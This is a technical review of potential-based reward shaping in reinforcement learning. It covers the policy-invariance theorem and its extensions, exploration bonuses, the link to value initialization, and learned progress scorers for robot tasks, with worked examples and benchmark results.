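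The end-state condition also matters when several agents learn together. Lu and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping preserves Nash equilibria, which are combinations of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. Each agent may have its own potential, but the potentials must be zero at the end. Grześ shows why with a two-step game in which two agents can receive 10, 9 or −10. Without shaping, no equilibrium leads to −10, because the first agent could switch to the route that earns 9. A large enough potential on the −10 outcome creates an equilibrium that leads to it.

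### Potentials that change during training

A scorer that trains alongside the agent gives the same state different potentials at different times. Devlin and Kudenko extended the theorem to this case in 2012. In their version, which Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, summarise, the added reward is

γΦ(s', t') − Φ(s, t),

where t and t' are the times at which the agent arrives in s and s'. The sum still telescopes, because the potential subtracted on leaving a state is the one added on entering it.

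To leave the best policy unchanged when the scorer is retrained, the program must store the potential it used when the agent entered a state. Suppose the scorer outputs 0.4 when the agent enters and 0.7 after an update. If the program subtracts 0.7 when the agent leaves, the visit lowers the agent's total reward by 0.3, ignoring discounting. Other routes may avoid this loss, so the update can change which route is best. Subtracting the stored 0.4 instead prevents the loss.

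Rescoring both states of a stored step with the current scorer also works, because every version of the scorer leaves the same policies optimal when there is a task reward. The agent's learned values will still be out of date after the scorer is updated, since they contain the old potential.

Neither method requires the scorer to be accurate or to stop changing. In an endless task, however, its outputs must stay bounded, because otherwise the last term, γ^N Φ(s_N), might not shrink to zero.

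### Potentials that depend on actions or history

Advice is often about actions rather than states. In 2003, Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan proposed potentials for state-action pairs, with the added reward γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a). The shaped value of an action is then Q*(s, a) − Φ(s, a). Because Φ(s, a) can differ between actions, subtracting it can change their ranking.

If an adviser correctly prefers the action worth 0.90 to the one worth 0.81, and gives them potentials of 0.5 and 0.2, their shaped values are 0.40 and 0.61. An agent that picks the highest shaped value then picks the wrong action. The agent can correct this by adding Φ(s, a) back to each shaped value when it chooses, which restores 0.90 and 0.81. This preserves the optimal policy, but the guarantee now depends on how the agent selects actions as well as on the reward.

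A potential can also depend on the states visited so far, and this needs no correction. Okudo and Yamada (2021), in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, asked people to name a few states that a good solution should pass through, and set the potential in proportion to the number of these subgoals the agent had reached in order. This number can't be read from the current state alone, since a robot may be in the same position before and after visiting the first subgoal. As in the usual proof, the shaped value equals the original value minus the potential of the history, which is already fixed when the agent chooses its next action. The proof covers endless episodes, so a task that ends also needs a final potential of zero.

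### The dispute over arbitrary advice

Advice may be hard for an expert to express as a potential. For example, an expert might want to encourage the same action in two states and give it a potential of 1 in both. If the action leads from one state to the other and the agent repeats it, the undiscounted difference in potential is 1 − 1 = 0, so the agent gets no added reward for following the advice. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) uses this example to motivate a method for converting any advice reward into potential-based form.

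Their method learns a second value function, Φ, from the negated advice. If A(s, a) is the advice reward, the Bellman equation for Φ is

Φ(s, a) = −A(s, a) + γE[Φ(s', a')].

Rearranging gives γE[Φ(s', a')] − Φ(s, a) = A(s, a), so once Φ has converged, the shaping reward equals the advice on average. Until then, the method treats Φ as a time-varying potential. Harutyunyan and colleagues concluded that the agent only needs to correct for the initial potential, Φ₀, and that no correction is needed if Φ starts at zero.

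They tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with the goal in the corner opposite the start and advice that rewarded every move right or down. Agents that received the advice as a plain bonus got worse over time because they learned to collect the bonus by moving in loops. Agents with the converted advice learned faster than agents without advice.

The method's two claims are in tension. If the converted reward equals the advice on average, the agent has the same incentives as under the plain bonus, and those can change the best policy. Behboudian and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, found the error. At time t, the shaped values differ from the original ones by the current potential, Φ_t, so correcting for Φ₀ is right only for the first action the agent ever takes.

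The original experiments tested only good advice, so they could not reveal the flaw. Behboudian and colleagues built a two-by-two grid in which an adviser rewards every move away from the goal. Agents that corrected for Φ_t settled on the shortest route, while agents using the 2015 method never did, even with more random exploration.

When the advice was good, agents using the corrected method learned more slowly than agents with no advice. Behboudian and colleagues explain that positive advice makes Φ more negative as training goes on. The agent adds back the latest Φ, which is lower than the one used in its earlier rewards, so the correction discourages the actions that the adviser recommends.

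Their alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the task reward alone. The agent learns Q from the task reward and Φ from the negated advice, and then chooses the action with the highest

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a).

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by a fixed amount after each episode until it reaches 0. From then on, the agent acts on the task reward alone. PIES found the shortest route despite the bad advice and learned faster with good advice, including on the larger grid and on a pole-balancing task.

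PIES gradually removes the advice, so its guarantee that the best policy is unchanged applies only once the advice is gone. How quickly the advice fades also matters. In the small grid, Behboudian and colleagues faded bad advice over 5 episodes and good advice over 50, after trying several settings for each. A designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good can't choose the rate that way.

### Bonuses for exploration

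Exploration bonuses are another kind of added reward that can change the optimum. They reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar states, usually according to a network that keeps training, so the bonus for a state depends on everything the agent has done before. In their 2024 work on such bonuses, Forbes and colleagues replace the separate conditions on Φ with a more general one. For an episode of N steps, the expected value of

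γ^(N−t)Φ_N − Φ_t

must not depend on the action at time t. Setting the final potential to zero is one way to satisfy this. Another is to let both terms depend on the action in ways that cancel.

Potential-based intrinsic motivation gives the agent its bonuses as usual, then subtracts them all on the last step, adjusted for discounting, so that they add up to zero over the episode. It requires that no bonus depend on later actions, which excludes bonuses for "empowerment", a measure of how much influence an agent's future actions could have.

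The adjustment for discounting is a serious weakness in long episodes. With γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 from the first step of a 1,000-step episode requires a deduction of about 23,000 on the last step. A more general version, generalized reward matching, lets the program subtract each bonus sooner, for example one step after adding it.

In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested these methods on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards. Agents whose bonuses were all subtracted at the end never scored a point. Agents whose bonuses were each subtracted one step later scored less than agents with an ordinary bonus that was never subtracted. Agents trained with PIES did well at first, but their scores fell sharply as the bonus faded out halfway through training. In a game this hard, agents seem to need the bonus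 for most of training, and each of these methods cancels or removes it.

The 2025 paper also proves that some added rewards preserve the optimal policies without being potential-based in the earlier sense. This is consistent with the 1999 theorem, which requires added rewards to be potential-based only if they must preserve the optimal policies in every environment. The new method, ADOPS, adapts the bonus to the particular environment. It separately estimates the task reward and the bonus that each action will bring. If an action brings less task reward than the current policy, ADOPS lowers its bonus as far as necessary to keep it less attractive overall. If an action brings at least as much, ADOPS raises its bonus where necessary to keep it at least as attractive.

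All versions of ADOPS beat the earlier optimality-preserving methods on the game. The best version, which introduces the correction gradually, also beat the unprotected bonus (p = 0.038, 20 runs per method). However, ADOPS's guarantee depends on good estimates of future task reward, which are hard to obtain when rewards are rare, while a potential-based reward is safe even if the agent has learned nothing about the task. The ADOPS proof also assumes that training settles only on policies that are stable in a specific sense.

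### Faulty task rewards and inferred rewards

Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy of the task reward, even if that reward doesn't describe what the designer wants. Suppose a simulator rewards a robot arm when a sensor registers an open microwave door, and the arm can also trigger the sensor by hitting it. If hitting the sensor is worth 0.90 and opening the door 0.81, hitting the sensor is still worth 0.09 more after shaping. A potential that rises as the door opens may lead the agent to open the door early in training, but it cannot make opening the door the optimal policy. To change the optimum, the designer has to fix the task reward or add a reward that is not policy-invariant.

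The theorem also limits what an observer can learn from behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an agent's reward from its actions, often assuming that the actions are optimal. But if a reward R explains the behaviour, R + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) explains it equally well for any Φ that meets the end-state condition. In the example with absurd potentials, an observer who sees the agent choose a could infer the plain task reward or a reward that gives 31 for stepping to y. Choosing a is optimal under both, even though the second seems to describe an agent strongly drawn to y.

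Adding a potential term is only one of the reward changes that leave the optimal policies unchanged. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse et al., 2022) extends the 1999 result by characterising all such changes for a given task. Multiplying the reward by a positive number is one example. A known environment allows others, such as adding small bonuses to actions that remain inferior even with the bonus. Combining several sources of data can narrow down the possible rewards.

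The difference matters when someone reuses an inferred reward in a new environment. If the inferred reward differs from the true reward only by a potential term, both have the same optimal policies there, as long as the discount factor is the same and end states still have zero potential. If it differs in some other way that happened to be harmless in the original environment, then by the necessity half of the theorem, optimizing the inferred reward will produce the wrong behaviour in some other environment.

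## What the invariance theorem does not promise

The theorem is about the best policy, which a real agent may never reach. The agent gets a limited number of attempts, sees only some of the states, and usually stores what it learns in a neural network that is only approximately right. Shaping affects which actions the agent tries during training, and so affects the policy it ends up with. A wrong potential therefore doesn't change which policy is optimal, but it can still prevent the agent from learning a good one.

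*RECREG* (2026), which describes a method for reinforcement learning under safety rules, reports results for automatically generated potential-based shaping on a small gridworld. One learning algorithm settled on a suboptimal policy, and another collapsed to a policy that was safe but earned no reward. A different shaping scheme on the same grid helped both algorithms.

### The potential as a first guess

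Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), one for each action in each state. After a step from s to s' with reward r, it changes the estimate by a fraction α, the learning rate, of the error

r + γ max Q(s', a') − Q(s, a).

Wiewiora (2003) compares two learners in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. One starts from a table Q₀ and receives the potential-based shaping reward at every step, while the other starts from Q₀ + Φ and receives no shaping reward. If both go through the same experiences, they make the same updates.

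The proof is by induction. At the start, neither table has changed, so the changes are equal. Suppose they are still equal after some number of updates. The shaped learner's next error includes γΦ(s') − Φ(s) because that is the shaping reward it received. The unshaped learner's error includes the same two terms because its estimates started higher by Φ(s') in the new state and by Φ(s) in the old one. The next changes are therefore equal too.

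In the earlier example with absurd potentials, state s had a potential of 5 and state y had 40, with γ = 0.9. A shaped learner whose estimates start at zero receives a reward of 31 for stepping from s to y, so with α = 0.1 it raises its estimate for s by 3.1. An unshaped learner whose estimates start at 5 for s and 40 for y computes an error of 0.9 × 40 − 5 = 31 and makes the same change.

The two tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state, so the learners act alike if their choices depend only on the differences between action values. This covers agents that always take the highest-valued action, agents that do so except for occasional random moves, and agents that choose by softmax, which gives better actions higher probabilities. The result requires a fixed potential, and it extends to Sarsa and other methods that correct one estimate using the next.

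A bad potential is thus a bad first guess that the agent has to unlearn. In the example, y is worth 0.9, but the agent initially values it at 40. Even if every later value is already correct, each visit to y removes only a tenth of the error. The agent must visit y 57 times before its estimate of y is low enough for it to prefer the better route.

Some guesses slow learning much more than others. Wiewiora cites earlier results on tasks where the agent must find a goal. If the starting values are too low, the search can take time exponential in the number of states and actions. If they are too high and the environment is deterministic, it takes only polynomial time. An agent with high starting values finds that every action it tries is worse than expected, so it moves on to actions it hasn't tried. An agent with low starting values may settle for the first action that turns out slightly better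 than expected.

### The ideal potential

The best first guess is the right answer. Let V*(s) be the optimal value function, meaning the return that an agent gets from s if it acts optimally. It equals the highest Q*(s, a) in that state. With Φ = V*, the expected shaped reward for action a is

E[R(s, a, s') + γV*(s')] − V*(s) = Q*(s, a) − max Q*(s, a').

This is 0 for a best action and negative for every other action. Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning*, conclude that an agent can recognise a mistake from the next reward, without waiting to see where it leads. An action's long-run shaped value is the same number, because the later shaped rewards are all 0 if the agent acts optimally from then on.

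In the two-route example, V* is 0.9 at s, 1 at x and 0.9 at y. With V* as the potential, the step to x gives 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 and the step to y gives 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.09. The shaping term now penalizes the worse step immediately by exactly the return lost, whereas the absurd potentials made that step look better by 38.7.

Anyone who knows V* has already solved the task, so Ng, Harada and Russell suggested approximating it. Klassen describes their test on an open grid where a move succeeds 80 percent of the time and each step gives a reward of −1. They divided the Manhattan distance to the goal by 0.8 to estimate the number of steps remaining, and used the negative of that estimate as the potential. Zou and colleagues instead learn an approximate V* from a family of similar tasks and apply it to new ones.

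Little theory exists on how much an imperfect potential helps. Bahrpeyma describes one account, by Laud and DeJong, based on the number of decisions between an action and an informative reward. This number is one with the ideal potential. If shaping makes it small, learning time depends on the size of a critical region of the environment rather than the size of the whole environment.

### A distance that leads into a dead end

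The Manhattan distance was a good potential on a grid without walls. In the maze below, each number is a cell's Manhattan distance to the goal, which is marked 0. The agent starts in the bracketed cell, and # is a wall. Another wall separates the two rows except at the left end and directly above the goal.

```
 7   6   5   4   3   2   1
 6  (5)  4   3   2   #   0
```

The only route to the goal takes nine moves: one left, one up, six right, and one down. An agent with only the task reward moves at random until it first reaches the goal, which takes 288 moves on average.

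With the score change added to the reward and discounting ignored, going right gives +1 three times and ends in a pocket, where bumping into the wall gives 0 and stepping back gives −1. The correct route begins with two moves that each give −1. If the agent has so far learned only these immediate rewards and makes a random move one time in ten, it takes any particular unattractive move with probability 0.025. It therefore makes the two correct opening moves in a row about once in 1,600 tries, compared with once in 16 for the agent that moves at random.

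The score is wrong only where the agent most needs guidance, and past the corner it leads straight to the goal. The pocket loses its advantage as the agent learns about later rewards, but this takes experience that an unshaped agent would not have needed. A potential based on the shortest path around the walls would avoid the problem.

*Keeping Your Distance* (2019) reports a similar trap in a larger maze. Agents rewarded according to their distance to the goal consistently headed for a corridor at the top and never reached the goal. That reward did not have the potential-based form, so the theorem did not guarantee even that the optimal policy would stay the same.

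Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested the exact form. Their agents crossed a nine-by-nine grid divided by a line of lava with one opening. The map changed with every attempt, and the agents could see only a small area around them. They learned with PPO, a widely used algorithm that adjusts the policy directly. Each type of reward had ten training runs of three million steps. These are the results for agents that saw a seven-by-seven area:

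| Potential | Final success rate | Share of early episodes that ended in lava |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 22.5% |
| Straight-line distance | 61% | 53.3% |
| Shortest-path distance | 93% | 28.9% |

"Early" means the first 500,000 steps. Agents learned faster with the shortest-path potential than with either alternative, including when they saw only a five-by-five area. The straight-line potential had no reliable effect on learning speed because results varied so much between runs. Unshaped agents mostly failed because they didn't find the opening, which the shortest-path potential leads through.

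The deaths happen because end states have a potential of zero, so the agent earns a shaping reward for stepping into lava, as it did for the pit in the earlier grid example. Halfway along the route, that reward is about 0.5 under the straight-line potential, while the best step toward the goal earns about 0.12. The task reward still makes lava the worse choice, but the agent has to learn this by dying. That is acceptable in a simulator but not on a physical robot.

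Even the better potential sometimes hurt learning. On an easier task with a wall instead of lava, three of the ten runs with the shortest-path potential and the smaller view got stuck in loops and never learned the task, while all ten unshaped runs learned it.

### Why adding a constant matters

Adding a constant c to the potential of every state except end states does not change how the potential ranks those states. It lowers the shaping reward by (1 − γ)c on each step that does not end the episode, and it changes the discounted total of every finished episode by the same amount, −c, so the best policy is unaffected. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 paper by Müller and Kudenko, shows that the choice of constant can still determine whether an agent learns in reasonable time.

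This happens because of the agent's first updates. Suppose every estimate starts at the same value, Q_init. When the agent first tries an action, its estimate rises only if the total reward for the step exceeds (1 − γ)Q_init. With γ = 0.95 and Q_init = 1, this threshold is 0.05. A step toward the goal that earns only a shaping reward of 0.03 therefore lowers the estimate, and the agent avoids an action it should repeat. If Q_init = −1, the threshold is −0.05, and even a step that slightly lowers the potential can raise the estimate.

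If ordinary steps have a task reward of r, the remedy is to shift every step's reward by

b = (1 − γ)Q_init − r,

which corresponds to adding c = r/(1 − γ) − Q_init to the potential. After this, the sign of the shaping reward alone determines whether an estimate rises or falls on the first update.

Müller and Kudenko show that the agent's starting value estimates affect how well even the ideal potential works. On a 25-by-25 grid with Φ = V*, agents whose estimates started at 1 or −1 had not settled on a good policy after 100,000 steps. Agents that started at 0 learned quickly but took much longer to become consistent, because an untried action looked exactly as good as the best one. Shifting the starting values by 0.01 fixed this by making untried actions look slightly worse than the best one.

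One experiment used the Manhattan distance plus a constant as the potential and tried starting values of −1, 0 and 1. When the only task reward was at the goal, agents learned the shortest route within 250,000 steps only if the constant matched the starting value. All the potentials ranked the states identically and gave the same optimal policy.

The remedy causes a problem at the end of an episode, where the potential must stay at zero. When each step gives a reward of −1 and estimates start at 0, the matching constant is −20. The agent then receives a shaping reward of roughly 20 whenever an episode ends, even if the time limit cut it off. In some runs the agent learned very quickly, while in others it kept returning to the place where an earlier episode had been cut off.

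The approach also worked with neural networks on two small control problems, with ten runs per setting. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart and earns 1 per step, shifts of zero or below sped up learning and positive shifts ruined it. In Mountain Car, where the agent must build up speed to climb a hill and loses 1 per step, the agent solved the task reliably only with shifts of 0 and 1, and 1 worked best. Both results match the sign that the formula predicts.

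Shifting the potential did not fix the looping agents, however. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that their negative potential was rewarding idleness, so they raised it by 1 to penalize standing still, but two of ten runs still never learned. They leave the cause open. One possible cause is the critic, the network that estimates future reward. Under shaping it has to learn V − Φ, and Φ depends on a position in the maze that the agent can't determine from its small view.

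Shaping with a learned scorer has another problem, because the scorer's output can change by tiny amounts between steps. If the potential is positive, an improvement smaller than (1 − γ)/γ times the current potential earns a negative shaping reward. With γ = 0.99 and a potential of 0.5, the threshold is about 0.005 per step. A robot that progresses steadily from 0 to 1 over 500 steps gains only 0.002 per step, so shaping penalises every step after about the first fifth. The discounted total is still correct, but the individual rewards discourage the right behaviour. Müller and Kudenko reduce the problem by making the potential grow exponentially.

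### The running humanoid

The 2023 study *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* was an early test of potential-based shaping on a complicated body, a simulated humanoid. Agents controlled its ten leg joints and had to make it run at commanded speeds and turning rates. The basic reward encouraged them to follow the commands and penalised jerky movement, falling and other faults. Three helper rewards encouraged an upright torso, a body height of 0.60 metres and well-aligned legs. One group of agents received only the basic reward, a second also received the helper rewards for the robot's current state, and a third received the basic reward and the changes in the helper rewards. Each group had ten runs.

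The agents rewarded for change learned only slightly faster and ended with slightly higher basic reward. Their clearer advantage was consistency between runs, with a variance of 0.946, compared with 1.905 for agents rewarded for the current state and 2.025 for agents without helper rewards. The researchers also varied the weight of each helper reward from a tenth to ten times its tuned value, which made little difference to the agents rewarded for change. At high weights, the agents rewarded for the current state gave up speed and steering to collect the helper rewards, especially the reward for an upright torso, because runners naturally lean and sway.

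Policy invariance would explain the tolerance to different weights, because ten times a potential is still a potential. But the researchers gave up strict invariance when they left γ out of the difference. Including it had made training unstable, which fits the problem with small improvements. The agents still discounted later rewards by 0.99, so a bonus for the current state remained, equal to one percent of the potential. That bonus is small enough to account for the tolerance. It also seems to have had only a weak effect on height. Agents rewarded for the current state ran at an average height of 0.596 metres, almost exactly the target, while agents rewarded for change ran at 0.639.

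### The agent's own estimate as potential

If V* is the ideal potential but unknown, the agent's current estimate of it is an obvious substitute. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) set Φ = ηV in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, where V is the current estimate and η is a fixed scaling factor. Wiewiora's equivalence does not apply because the potential changes with every update. They also prove that no fixed potential would produce the same updates.

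For agents that store their values in a table, they prove that learning converges and preserves the best actions if η lies between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). With γ = 0.99, the upper limit is about 0.005. Their experiments on 40 Atari games used strengths from 0.5 to 10, so the proof doesn't cover the settings that gave the gains. A strength of about 2 worked best overall.

Each game had five runs of ten million steps per setting. The typical score, as a percentage of human performance, rose from 45 to 60. With the best shaping strength chosen for each game, agents improved by more than 10 percent on 21 games and did worse on 6. This count makes the method look better than it is, because the best of six noisy averages will often beat a single baseline by luck. On those 6 games, every strength tested did worse than no shaping.

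The source of the gains is unclear, since the potential contains no outside knowledge. Adamczyk and colleagues show that, for a simple form of value learning, the method is equivalent to multiplying the learning rate by 1 + η and dividing the rewards by 1 + η. The equivalence is looser for the Atari agents, which used a different update. But they all had the same nominal learning rate, so some of the improvement may come from faster updates rather than better guidance.

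The researchers also found that the potential worked much better when computed with the network being trained than with the slowly updated copy that such agents keep for stability. *SLOPE* (2026), which trains agents on experience simulated by a learned model of the environment, uses the slow copy. The better choice may depend on the type of agent.

### Potentials from a vision-language model

In their 2026 robot-arm experiments, Müller and Kudenko took the missing knowledge from a vision-language model. They trained a scorer on the model's comparisons and converted the scorer's output into a potential between 0 and 0.9. They kept the maximum below the task reward of 1 so that reaching the goal would still bring a positive reward after the shaping term subtracted the previous state's potential.

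The model made 20 comparisons for every 4,000 training steps, or about 5,000 in a full run of a million steps. On the button and window tasks, all five runs came close to the best policy within 200,000 steps. Only 59.4 percent of the model's comparisons on the button task were correct, yet the agents learned that task faster than agents trained with a hand-designed reward that used the exact positions of the gripper and the button.

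The labels for the kitchen tasks came from a different, smaller model and were more accurate, at 75.3 percent for the microwave, 70.2 percent for the stove burner and 60.4 percent for the light switch. Agents still learned these tasks more slowly and less reliably. The kitchen arm has more joints to control, so label accuracy alone doesn't predict how well shaping will work on a task.

To isolate the effect of accuracy, Müller and Kudenko replaced the model with a program that had the correct labels and flipped a chosen share of them at random. They did 20 runs per setting on the door task. More accurate labels generally led to faster learning, with a clear benefit at 60 percent accuracy and above. Agents still learned the task when every label was wrong, which is consistent with the theorem.

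The results for mostly wrong labels are harder to interpret. Müller and Kudenko write that these agents tended to do worse than unshaped agents early in training, but also that all the shaped agents outperformed the unshaped ones. Both statements can be true if the shaped agents overtook the unshaped ones later. Müller and Kudenko suggest that exploring in the wrong direction may still be better than barely exploring. Wiewiora's equivalence offers a possible reason by analogy. A positive potential acts like high starting values, which push an agent to try new actions whether or not the potential ranks states correctly.

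Random flips are also a mild error. When similar pairs have contradictory labels, the scorer learns to give both items in a pair similar scores, which flattens the potential. This was the main fault of the model that labelled the button, window, drawer and door tasks, which chose the second image at least 80 percent of the time whatever the images showed. The Manhattan distance in the maze, by contrast, is wrong in the same way on every visit, and more data of that kind would only make a learned scorer more confident in the error.

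## How a score is learned, and what its differences require of it

The errors in a learned score depend mainly on how its designers label the training data. The painting agents' discriminators learned from genuine and imitation pairs. Most scorers for robots learn from videos of people or robots completing a task. Later frames are usually closer to completion, so their order provides the labels. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys these progress models. Most output a score for a single state, while others output a ranking or the change between two states.

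### Elapsed time as the label

The simplest label for frame t of a successful video with T frames is t/T, so the frame halfway through gets 0.5. This assumes the task advances at a steady rate. Zhang and colleagues point out that progress stalls while a robot waits, searches or aligns a part, and jumps when it completes a subgoal. If a robot waits for four seconds of a ten-second video, the labels rise by 0.4 during the wait without any progress on the task.

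A robot can also move without making progress. *Grana* (2026), a method for scoring long robot tasks, includes an example in which a robot loses a screw with 6/9 of its task complete. For the next 19 seconds, it picks up a drill, carries it to the empty hole and puts it back. *Grana*'s label stays at 6/9 until the robot has picked up the screw again and inserted it, then rises to 7/9. The whole subtask takes 37 seconds, so a label proportional to time would have risen about halfway from 6/9 to 7/9 during those 19 seconds.

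A scorer that receives the whole video so far can fit time labels by counting frames. To prevent this, the designers of one such model, ReWiND, mark the position of only the first frame, as Liang, Lin and colleagues explain in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026).

A scorer that receives only the current image can't count frames, but it can confuse two stages that look alike. *TimeRewarder* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an arm that passes through the same view twice, first while reaching for a drawer and again while withdrawing after placing an object. In a six-image sequence where the first visit is four steps from the end and the second is one step from it, the scorer learns the average, 2.5. The learned distances along the sequence are then 5, 2.5, 3, 2, 2.5 and 0, which gives score-change rewards of 2.5, −0.5, 1, −0.5 and 2.5. These still add up to 5,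 but two correct steps are penalized. Giving the scorer several recent images would let it distinguish the two visits.

Successful videos also contain few setbacks. Designers often add some by playing a demonstration backward with labels that fall. But a dropped cup doesn't look like a lifted cup in reverse, and Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, note that reversed video can show physically implausible events. They instead marked the real mistakes in 3,156 recordings of a robot handling parcels and medicine bottles. During a mistake, their label falls no faster than it had been rising, so a harmless fumble and a serious drop that last equally long can lower it by the same amount. The mistakes cover only 1.3 percent of the frames, and every recording ends in success, so a scorer trained on this data still gets no example of a failed task.

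### Distance to a goal image

Another approach is to give the scorer a picture of the finished task and measure how far the current image is from it. Comparing pixels would work badly, so Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, train a network φ that turns each image into a list of numbers. The score of image o for goal image g is the distance between their lists:

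L(o) = ‖φ(o) − φ(g)‖.

Their method, VIP, trains φ so that this distance approximates the discounted number of steps left to the goal. Along a video, each frame's distance should equal 1 plus γ times the next frame's distance, and the distance at the goal should be 0. VIP learns from clips of people's everyday activities and treats the last frame of each clip as the goal, so it doesn't need human labels or records of the actions.

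VIP's reward is the decrease in this distance from one image to the next. Ma and colleagues set Φ = −L, split this reward into potential-based shaping plus (1 − γ)Φ(s'), and conclude that it preserves the optimal policy. But VIP has no separate task reward, so the policy it preserves is the optimal one for (1 − γ)Φ(s'). That term rewards closeness to the goal image as the network measures it, so it includes the network's errors.

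VIP assumes that people in the videos move fairly directly toward the last frame, and that one image can stand for every way of finishing the task. *PRM-as-a-Judge* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample to the second assumption, in which two successful grasps have different wrist angles. Because the grasps look different, a goal-image score generally ranks one above the other. An agent can then earn reward by turning its wrist to match the goal image.

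### Rankings of states or attempts

People often find it easier to choose the better of two images or attempts than to give either one a number. A scorer can learn from such choices through the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the probability that a judge prefers a to b at

1 / (1 + e^(−[Φ(a) − Φ(b)])).

Training adjusts Φ to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. The judge can be a person or a vision-language model, as in Müller and Kudenko's experiments. The choices can also come from the order of frames in a video, which again assumes that later frames are better.

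The difference between two learned scores depends on how consistently judges preferred one item to the other. If judges prefer b to a 60 percent of the time, the fitted difference is 0.41. If they prefer d to c 99 percent of the time, it is 4.6. A step from c to d then earns eleven times the reward of a step from a to b, even if both complete the same amount of work, because judges could see its effect more easily. Liang and colleagues therefore treat such scores as meaningful only for ordering items like those in the training comparisons.

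An ordering of states is enough if there is no discounting and the outcome of each action is certain, since the agent then only needs to pick the best end state. When the agent has to weigh a safe action against a risky one, or an early gain against a later one, the sizes of the differences in score matter too.

Some sets of choices don't fit any score. If most judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a score would have to satisfy Φ(A) > Φ(B) > Φ(C) > Φ(A), which is impossible. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) shows that such cycles, which can arise when designers pool many people's preferences, set a lower bound on how poorly any single score fits the data.

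### Direct prediction of the change

A model can also predict the reward directly instead of scoring each state. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced VLAC, which takes a "before" image, an "after" image and a task description. It outputs a positive number if the second image shows the task closer to completion and a negative one if it shows the task further away. Its training data includes more than 3,000 hours of human video and 1,200 hours of robot video.

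The label for a pair of frames is the time between them divided by the time remaining after the "before" frame. In a ten-second video, going from second 2 to second 6 uses four of the remaining eight seconds, so the label is +0.5. Zhai and colleagues again assume that progress rises with time. They correct for waiting by setting the label to 0 when the two images differ by less than 1 percent, but this would not detect the lack of progress by *Grana*'s robot, which moved a lot. They also pair some videos with the wrong task description and label those changes 0, so that the model learns to use the description.

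Swapping the two images changes the size of the label as well as its sign. Going from second 6 back to second 2 covers four seconds, and four seconds remain at second 6, so the label is −1. Zhai and colleagues allow for this when they combine changes. If v is the progress so far and c is the predicted change, the new progress is v + c(1 − v). At second 2, v is 0.2, so the forward change gives 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6, and the backward change then gives 0.6 − 1 × 0.4 = 0.2. The labels are consistent under this rule, but not if a program simply adds them up as rewards.

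TimeRewarder also predicts changes, but its label is the time between two frames divided by the length of the whole video, so swapping the frames changes only the label's sign.

### Ordering failures and reversals

A score whose changes serve as rewards has to rank states correctly, including those reached in failed attempts or after a setback, whatever labels it is trained on. Otherwise the agent earns reward for making things worse.

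The usual test covers only part of this. It measures the rank correlation between a model's scores and the order of the frames in successful videos, where 1 means that every later frame scores higher. A score that tracked only elapsed time would also get a 1, and Zhang and colleagues point out that smooth, successful demonstrations can't show whether a model measures progress or elapsed time.

On videos with mistakes, the test can penalise a correct score. Suppose a robot drops something before the fourth of five frames, so its true progress is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.5. A scorer that outputs these numbers gets a correlation of 0.5, while the stopwatch still gets 1. Wang and colleagues avoid this by comparing scores with labels that fall during mistakes.

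Zhang and colleagues list other tests, such as agreement with human progress ratings, correct ranking of attempts and sensitivity to the task description. Each checks a different property, and a model can pass one and fail another.

Liang and colleagues tested 27 models on real failures. Their benchmark has 1,117 videos of robots attempting 52 tasks, with labels that withdraw credit when the robot undoes its work. These are some of the results, including a control that outputs only the elapsed time:

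| Model | Order correlation on successful videos | Share of setbacks detected | Share of reported setbacks that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time only | 1.000 | 0% | – |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.807 | 4% | 21% |
| Robometer-4B | 0.832 | 26% | 18% |
| VLAC-8B | 0.414 | 29% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.929 | 24% | 70% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.898 | 24% | 74% |

The first three models are trained to score robots, while Claude and GPT are general-purpose models that received the whole video in order. None of the 27 models tracked setbacks reliably. About one in ten labelled changes was a setback, so VLAC-8B's reports of setbacks were little better than random guesses. When GPT-6.1 Sol compared two images at a time instead of receiving the whole video, it detected 36 percent of setbacks, but only 33 percent of the setbacks it reported were real.

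RoboReward uses five grades, and its output stayed the same through about three quarters of the changes. Yet it was among the best at identifying completed attempts from their final scores. A model can be useful for selecting videos but a poor source of step-by-step rewards.

Misplaced objects were especially hard to detect. General-purpose models flagged dropped objects fairly often, but they flagged a placement at the wrong destination barely more often than any other moment. Such a placement looks like success unless the model checks it against the instruction.

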